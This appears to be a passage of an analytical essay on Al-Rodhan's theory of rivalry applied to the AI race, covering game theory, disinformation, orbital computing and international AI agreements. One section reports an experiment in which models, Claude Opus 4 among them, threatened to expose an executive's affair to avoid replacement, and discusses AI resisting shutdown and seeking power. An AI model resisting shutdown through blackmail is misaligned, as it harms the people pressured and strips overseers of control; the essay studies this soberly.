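Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traced the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers had traced it to states' preferences. A government worries about a rival's lead when the rival could use that lead against it. An essay on E-IR concludes that cooperation is feasible when fighting would bring heavy losses and has poor prospects when the losses would be light. On this view, *k*, a government's sensitivity to relative gains, can change with circumstances. An agreement that made an AI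 lead harder to turn into a military victory would lower *k* even if leaders' thinking stayed the same.

If Al-Rodhan is right about human psychology, *k* would be harder to reduce than Powell's account implies. In the August 2026 essay, he writes that people's neurochemical rewards grow when they compare themselves with others. This would give leaders a reason to care about their lead even when it could not hurt anyone. It would also make Al-Rodhan's own advice to pursue absolute gains harder to follow.

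Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states, but showed that they matter much less if the original game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still if there are more than two competitors. Suppose a deal gives A 2 units and B 3, while C stays out and gets nothing. A falls 1 unit behind B but moves 2 ahead of C, so a government that cares about its position still has a reason to sign. The game above supports Snidal's first point, because restraint remains stable when concern about the lead is mild. His second point is less reassuring for AI, because the contest for the most advanced systems is mainly between two countries.

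Al-Rodhan replies that others' losses come back to harm the winner. In the game, suppose the damage to the restrained state reduces the lone rusher's payoff by half a unit, through lost trade or instability. The rusher's payoff falls to 2.5 and its lead to 1.5, so rushing is worth 2.5 + 1.5*k*, and restraint now fails only when *k* exceeds 1. This fairly small loss doubles the amount of rivalry that restraint can withstand, but only if leaders expect the loss and care about it. They might ignore it if the harm would arrive after they had left office, or if they thought victory would let them shield their country from it.

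### Superintelligence as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply a similar game to superintelligence. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions imply that the race is extremely dangerous. A rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. The developers, in their hurry, might lose control of a system able to defeat the armies of great powers. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

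They conclude that winning alone is worse than mutual restraint, which makes the race a *trust dilemma* with the same structure as the example above. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. These payoffs favour restraint far more than those in the earlier example. A state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, and *k* would have to exceed 4 before relative gains made racing alone more attractive than mutual restraint. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect monitoring could be enough.

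The weak point is the payoff of 2 for winning alone. A government confident that it could avoid war and keep control of the system might value victory above 10, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Distrust can also lead a cautious government to race. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the United States regards Chinese superintelligence as just as bad as losing control, it will build the system itself.

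Katzke and Futerman reach their hopeful conclusion without a theory of emotion, and Al-Rodhan's theory makes that conclusion harder to reach. They suggest that two governments that could show each other they were reliably rational would need little else to trust each other. But if fear can make leaders strike first, as Al-Rodhan believes, neither government can give the other much assurance that it will act rationally.

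### Grievances and AI-made disinformation

*Transcultural security* concerns relations between cultures and the historical grievances that cross borders. It matters to the AI race because these grievances affect how far governments trust each other. Al-Rodhan uses the term *strategic culture* for the inherited assumptions, myths and grievances through which a state interprets the world. In GCSP's *Neuro-Rational-Physicalism (NRP) and its Implications for Governance, Geostrategy and Global Order* (2026), he argues that a history of humiliation or anxiety about status can lead leaders to mistake routine events for threats to their country's existence.

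Historical memory may shape the AI rivalry between China and the United States. Chinese schools teach the period from the First Opium War to 1949 as a century of humiliation by foreign powers, and a government with that memory may see a ban on chip sales as another attempt to hold the country down. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", treating a commercial product as a national defeat like the Soviet satellite launch that shocked the United States in 1957.

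Al-Rodhan's statistics support his case less well. In the 2025 GCSP essay, he writes that 89 per cent of current conflicts are in countries with low intercultural dialogue and that three-quarters of major conflicts have a cultural dimension. He names no source for either figure. UNESCO has also published the 89 per cent figure, but it does not show that poor dialogue causes war, since war also destroys dialogue. And a conflict can have a cultural dimension even if its main cause is land or money.

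AI could worsen grievances by making false evidence easier to produce. Al-Rodhan argues that information that makes people feel good about their identity or status activates the brain's reward systems, and that they may then take a correction as a threat. He concludes that fact-checking alone often fails, and recommends teaching digital literacy and critical thinking before people encounter falsehoods.

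Events in 2025 support part of this. During four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May, a doctored video that appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets spread widely online. The two countries have fought over Kashmir since 1947, so theirs is the kind of relationship Al-Rodhan has in mind. But the many false claims did not prevent a ceasefire, and it is hard to tell whether they prolonged the fighting.

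Experiments show that AI can change political opinions, though not quite in the way Al-Rodhan describes. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, which suggests that many apparent facts can work better than an appeal to emotion. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Evidence presented by AI can also weaken false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 20 per cent on average after they talked with an AI model that answered their particular arguments, and the effect lasted at least two months. Neither study tested hatred between nations, which may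 be harder to change.

Unequal control of AI could create grievances of a different kind. Since the computing power for AI is concentrated in the United States and China, most other countries will probably depend on foreign systems. In a former colony, people may resent it if a foreign company's chatbot explains their independence war to their children, or if a foreign government can cut off the AI that their hospitals use. They could resent this even if every answer were accurate, because the grievance is about who is in charge. Such resentment follows from Al-Rodhan's claim that states need recognition and inclusion, but there is still little evidence of how strongly people feel it.

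### How dignity is supposed to keep rivalry peaceful

Al-Rodhan thinks competition stays productive when governance meets nine *dignity needs*. By dignity he means recognition as well as the absence of humiliation. In the August 2026 essay, he assigns three needs to each trait in his account of human nature:

- Reason, security and human rights moderate emotion.
- Accountability, transparency and justice restrain amorality.
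- Opportunity, innovation and inclusiveness direct egoism into useful work.

An engineer who is safe, expects to be promoted fairly and is held accountable for mistakes can satisfy their ambition by building a better product. If the same engineer fears arrest or knows that only insiders are promoted, sabotaging a colleague may seem safer. Al-Rodhan applies the same reasoning to states.

Dignity is also Al-Rodhan's best answer to Grieco. He concedes that people will not flourish equally even under good governance, but claims that everyone will accept this because the system is fair. In the game's terms, fairness would lower *k*. Some evidence from individuals supports him. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people in a bargaining game would accept smaller shares when chance had set the split than when a self-interested partner had, so they objected partly to how the inequality came about. Her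 finding does not show whether governments would behave the same way when the unequal share is military power.

To test the theory, researchers would need to measure dignity separately from peace. Al-Rodhan's call for measurable indicators is the right start, but the list of needs would have to stay fixed, and his 2025 GCSP essay counts eight instead of nine, leaving out innovation. Researchers would also need to score countries before a crisis, since otherwise they could explain any aggression by finding an unmet need afterwards. They would have to separate security from the other eight needs too, because realists already expect frightened states to be dangerous.

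The closest existing evidence is that established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other. This fits Al-Rodhan's theory, because accountability, transparency and human rights are stronger in democracies. But democracies have often fought non-democracies, which limits what this evidence can predict about the United States and China.

A more direct test would measure *k* itself. Researchers could tell some officials or voters that a rival had publicly treated their country as an equal, and tell others that the rival had snubbed it. They could then offer everyone a hypothetical AI agreement that benefits both countries but the rival more. If Al-Rodhan is right, the people who heard about respect should accept a larger gap. If acceptance depended only on whether the rival could turn its gains into weapons, as Powell's account would suggest, the result would count against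 him. The United States already fits his view poorly. It has more security and recognition than almost any other state, yet it has tried to keep its lead in AI by denying its main rival advanced chips.

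## Cooperative governance of AI and the problem of superintelligence

Al-Rodhan wants governments to write rules for AI before a disaster forces them to act. In *Ethics in the Age of AI* (March 2025), he argued that the existing rules are a patchwork of voluntary codes and non-binding treaties. He doubts that new international rights would be enough, citing the law professor Eric Posner's point that some governments accept human rights and still torture people. He calls for a coalition of philosophers, neuroscientists, engineers, social scientists and policymakers. It would be guided by Neuro-Techno-Philosophy, his name for the study of how new technologies may change the human mind, whereas neurophilosophy studies the mind as it is now.

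Al-Rodhan cites Chile as one example of progress. Its government worked with the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste before amending the constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Two years later, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. Experts helped to shape the rule, but enforcing it took a court, and a great power that broke an agreement on AI would face no such court.

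### What he asks of companies and governments

Al-Rodhan's most concrete list of measures appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an essay for the *Oxford Political Review*. Companies would set up ethics committees and spend more on protecting data. Each government would create a commission to pool what officials, companies and engineers know, and an authority to turn that knowledge into policy. Governments would also pay for retraining and make technology giants liable for more of the harm they cause. He gives the example of Section 230, a 1996 American law that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Internationally, he supports Eleonore Pauwels's proposal for a UN observatory, where governments and companies would work through possible futures together.

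In *AI must be regulated just like any other technology*, Al-Rodhan (2023) also called for stronger antitrust enforcement and fairer sharing of AI resources. He compared today's technology giants to the British East India Company, which came to rule much of South Asia because regulation was weak. His publication list on Sustainable History also includes two letters to *The Times* that year, on "ethical" AI inspections and on the danger of uncontrolled AI. It also lists a February 2025 piece for the Munich Security Conference that called for the same coalition of experts.

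Some of these measures are much stronger than others. A liability law lets injured people sue, whereas a company can ignore its own ethics committee. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after protests over its membership. None of these measures would stop a government from rushing an AI weapon into service, which is the main danger in Al-Rodhan's account of the AI race.

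### Data centres in orbit

Al-Rodhan's most detailed recent case for early rules concerns computing in space. In *Space and AI*, a March 2026 essay in Engelsberg Ideas, he notes that American and Chinese firms plan to put large data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost continuous and no power grid limits them.

The projects were at an early stage when he wrote. A Chinese consortium had launched the first 12 satellites of a computing network in May 2025, and the American start-up Starcloud had put a single advanced Nvidia chip into orbit that November. Google planned two test satellites for early 2027. SpaceX had asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites.

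Cooling is a serious obstacle, although Al-Rodhan counts the vacuum as a help. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite must radiate it. A panel at 27°C radiates roughly 830 watts per square metre, counting both faces. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 120,000 square metres of panel, or about 17 football pitches, and more to shed the heat the panels absorb from the Sun. Hotter panels could be smaller, but the chips would be harder to keep cool.

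Al-Rodhan worries that a few American and Chinese firms would control these platforms. Countries with strained power grids, such as India, South Africa and Brazil, might find it cheaper to train AI in orbit than at home. They would then supply data and buy services while the profits and control stayed abroad. Much of this dependence already exists on the ground, but moving the computing to orbit would take away some of these countries' leverage. Brazil can inspect or close a data centre near São Paulo, but not a foreign satellite. However, any state with good telescopes could estimate the size of the satellite's solar panels, and from that the upper limit on its computing.

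He also fears that one state will mistake another's routine manoeuvre for an attack. For example, a Chinese data centre in orbit might move to avoid debris and pass close to an American spy satellite. In *AI in Outer Space* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment interview, the space law specialist Almudena Azcárate Ortega says that movements in orbit are generally slow and predictable, and some take days. American officials would often have time to ask what was happening. But she agrees that AI could raise tensions, because outsiders may not understand why it moved the satellite. She also warns that an attacker could feed false data to the AI steering a satellite and make the satellite hit another, although there is no documented case of this.

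Space law has fewer gaps than Al-Rodhan suggests. He asks whether the state, the software developer or the operator would be responsible if an AI-controlled spacecraft caused a collision. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. The Liability Convention of 1972 requires a state that launches an object to pay for any damage it causes on the ground, regardless of fault. For damage in orbit, however, the victim has to show fault. If an AI steering system makes a bad choice that no engineer could have foreseen, it is unclear whether anyone was at fault.

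The law on data is also incomplete. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so American law would apply aboard an American data centre in orbit. Kenya could not send inspectors there to enforce its privacy law. It could still fine a company that sells services in Kenya, as European regulators fine foreign companies that mishandle Europeans' data, but the company might leave a small market rather than obey.

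### Homo HURAQUS

Al-Rodhan sees orbital computing as part of a larger change that he calls *Homo HURAQUS*, a name taken from humanoid robotics, AI superintelligence, quantum intelligence and synthetic biology. In GCSP's *Homo HURAQUS 2050* (2025), he describes a hybrid entity that may emerge beside *Homo sapiens*, or even succeed it, within a few decades. He is inconsistent about what it is, also calling it a "conceptual marker" for the direction of technology in that essay but "a likely rival to Homo sapiens" in GCSP's *Homo HURAQUS 2050 and the Disruptive Techno-Convergence Era* (2026). The difference matters for governance because a legislature can regulate robots or laboratories, but not a technological direction.

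Al-Rodhan writes that the convergence of these technologies "cannot be halted, but it can be guided". His view of human nature suggests a reason: states seeking power and prestige will not give up technologies that offer both. But the same states would have to accept guidance, and they would be tempted to break its rules too. Guidance requires smaller sacrifices, though a halt might be easier to verify because any very large training run would break it.

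Stopping one of the four technologies would also be enough to prevent the full combination. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that superintelligence should be banned because its makers would be ceding control of the most powerful weapon ever seen to the weapon itself. Training the largest models takes advanced chips that only a few factories can make, so governments would have a practical place to enforce a ban. Human reproductive cloning provides some precedent, since dozens of countries forbid it and nobody is known to have achieved it. However, cloning offers no military advantage, so it was much easier to give up.

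### Would a superintelligence want power?

Al-Rodhan's February 2026 essay *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* cites predictions of human-level AI by around 2030 to 2035 and of superintelligence by 2040. By the end of 2026, some forecasters expected superintelligence much sooner. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the group is right, governments may have closer to one year than ten to write preventive rules. Al-Rodhan's emphasis has also shifted, since in 2023 he urged regulators to concentrate on existing threats as well as distant scenarios.

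Al-Rodhan describes two ways in which a superintelligence could threaten humanity. In one, it is indifferent to people, and when they ask it to stop climate change, it decides that eliminating them is the most efficient method. In the other, it becomes conscious, forms its own priorities and acquires something like the human will to dominate. It might then manipulate people, or seize power grids, banks and nuclear command systems.

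The second possibility does not follow from his theory, which traces the human appetite for power to brain chemistry. Computers have no dopamine, and their closest equivalent is reinforcement learning, a training method in which software compares expected and actual rewards and adjusts its behaviour. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons signal a similar difference. But learning in a similar way does not produce the same desires. Humans enjoy status because they descend from primates that sought it, while a model that developers reward for correct computer code has no obvious reason to enjoy it.

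A better argument for the claim is that power is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it. A system asked to cure a disease can run more experiments if it has more money and computers, and it cannot finish if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if it enjoys neither. Al-Rodhan comes close to this argument when he warns of "catastrophic subgoals", meaning harmful steps toward an innocent goal.

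Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. In a simplified version, a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If its goal is random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, so staying on is the better choice for three goals out of four. If a running machine could choose among 99 outcomes, staying on would be better for 99 goals out of 100. The random goal is the argument's weak point, because developers try to give their systems particular goals and can train them to accept shutdown, though they cannot yet be sure that the training will work in unfamiliar situations.

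Experiments offer some support. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models from several companies access to a fictional firm's emails, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of trials. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid replacement, and the models may have been imitating stories about computers that behave like this.

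If an AI seeks power because power is useful, it could do so without being conscious, just as a chess program protects its queen without feeling anything. Meeting the dignity needs that Al-Rodhan describes would not remove the danger. Recognition may calm a humiliated government, but a machine that seeks more computers for its work would still seek them if people treated it with respect. Limiting its access to money, networks and weapons would help more.

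Those limits could conflict with his view that machines with subjective experience would warrant moral consideration, though he fears that granting full moral status to beings that lack vulnerability or accountability would undermine human dignity. He does not take the question further. If a conscious system did not want to be switched off, switching it off might wrong it, even if that were the safest choice for humans.

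Symbiotic realism also offers less hope for relations between people and a superintelligence than for relations between states. The United States and China trade with each other and can hurt each other, so both can gain from restraint. A superintelligence able to run its own factories and power stations might not need people or have any reason to fear them. If so, governments have to reach an agreement with one another before anyone builds such a system.

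### What an agreement would have to settle

Such a bargain would have to settle who decides, what the parties limit, how they check compliance and what happens to violators. The table compares Al-Rodhan's measures with three other efforts.

| | Who decides | What is limited | How compliance is checked | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Rodhan's measures | Governments and companies, with expert advice | Companies' misuse of data and market power | Ethics committees, national authorities | Lawsuits and antitrust cases against companies; nothing specific for states |
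| Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks | Participating governments | AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or irreversible loss of human control | Tests before release, incident reports | Possible loss of customers or insurance |
| US-China alert system | The two governments | Nothing; it covers warnings about incidents | Each side reports on itself | No announced penalty |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Governments, by consensus | Weapons that attack without human intervention | Not agreed | Not agreed |

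Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposed the Global Compact in *The Essential Convergence* (2026) and launched it in Geneva on 6 July 2026. GCSP co-hosted the launch, but the proposal is not Al-Rodhan's work. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes its five parts. An international accord would define unacceptable uses, and a protocol would set common standards for managing the risks. Governments would share reports of incidents and near misses, and an insurance scheme would reward careful developers. The most dangerous scientific models would need approval from both their developer and independent overseers before release.

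According to ICT4Peace, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested at the launch that countries treat a model as high-risk if its training used more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Inspectors could compare this figure with records of chips and electricity, so it is far easier to check than a promise to respect dignity. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so over time a fixed threshold would miss dangerous models.

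The group proposes to handle enforcement through *demand-side governance*, in which countries that import AI set safety conditions for it. A developer that wanted to sell to Brazilian hospitals, for example, would need to meet Brazil's standards. This partly answers Al-Rodhan's worry about dependent states, because it gives countries without advanced models of their own some power over those who have them. It would do less about the most serious risks. An army that builds AI for its own use would not have to meet importers' conditions, and a system might escape its developer's control before anyone tried to sell it.

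Thomas Greminger, who directs GCSP, calls the compact "a rather light form of regulation" in *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). He thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate. He notes that states with very different world views recently agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty to protect the ocean. However, neither agreement required a great power to give up a major military advantage.

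The United States and China have begun with more limited steps. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. On 20 September, he met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Meanwhile, President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to Roytburg's (2026) *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

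Bessent announced a new AI dialogue in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

Even a simple channel could be valuable. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and damaged Chinese power stations, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the caller would have to admit an embarrassing failure and reveal something about its models, so each side has a reason to stay silent. The other side must also be willing to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

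The talks fit Al-Rodhan's theory in that two rivals looked for a common interest without ending their rivalry. But they seem to have cooperated because both feared accidents and terrorists, and he usually treats fear as the emotion most likely to divide states.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA objected that the pledge had no means of enforcement.

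A ban on autonomous weapons is harder to agree on than a warning system. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. In his March 2025 essay, Al-Rodhan attributes the lack of a ban partly to Russian and American opposition. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, but the Assembly cannot impose a treaty. The mandate of the Convention's negotiators ran until a review conference in November 2026.

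Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 several countries near Russia decided to leave the treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines. A drone that waits for an operator's approval today could attack without it after a software update, and an inspector who examined only the hardware would see no difference. Inspectors would need access to the software and to records of who approved each strike, both of which armies have strong reasons to keep secret.
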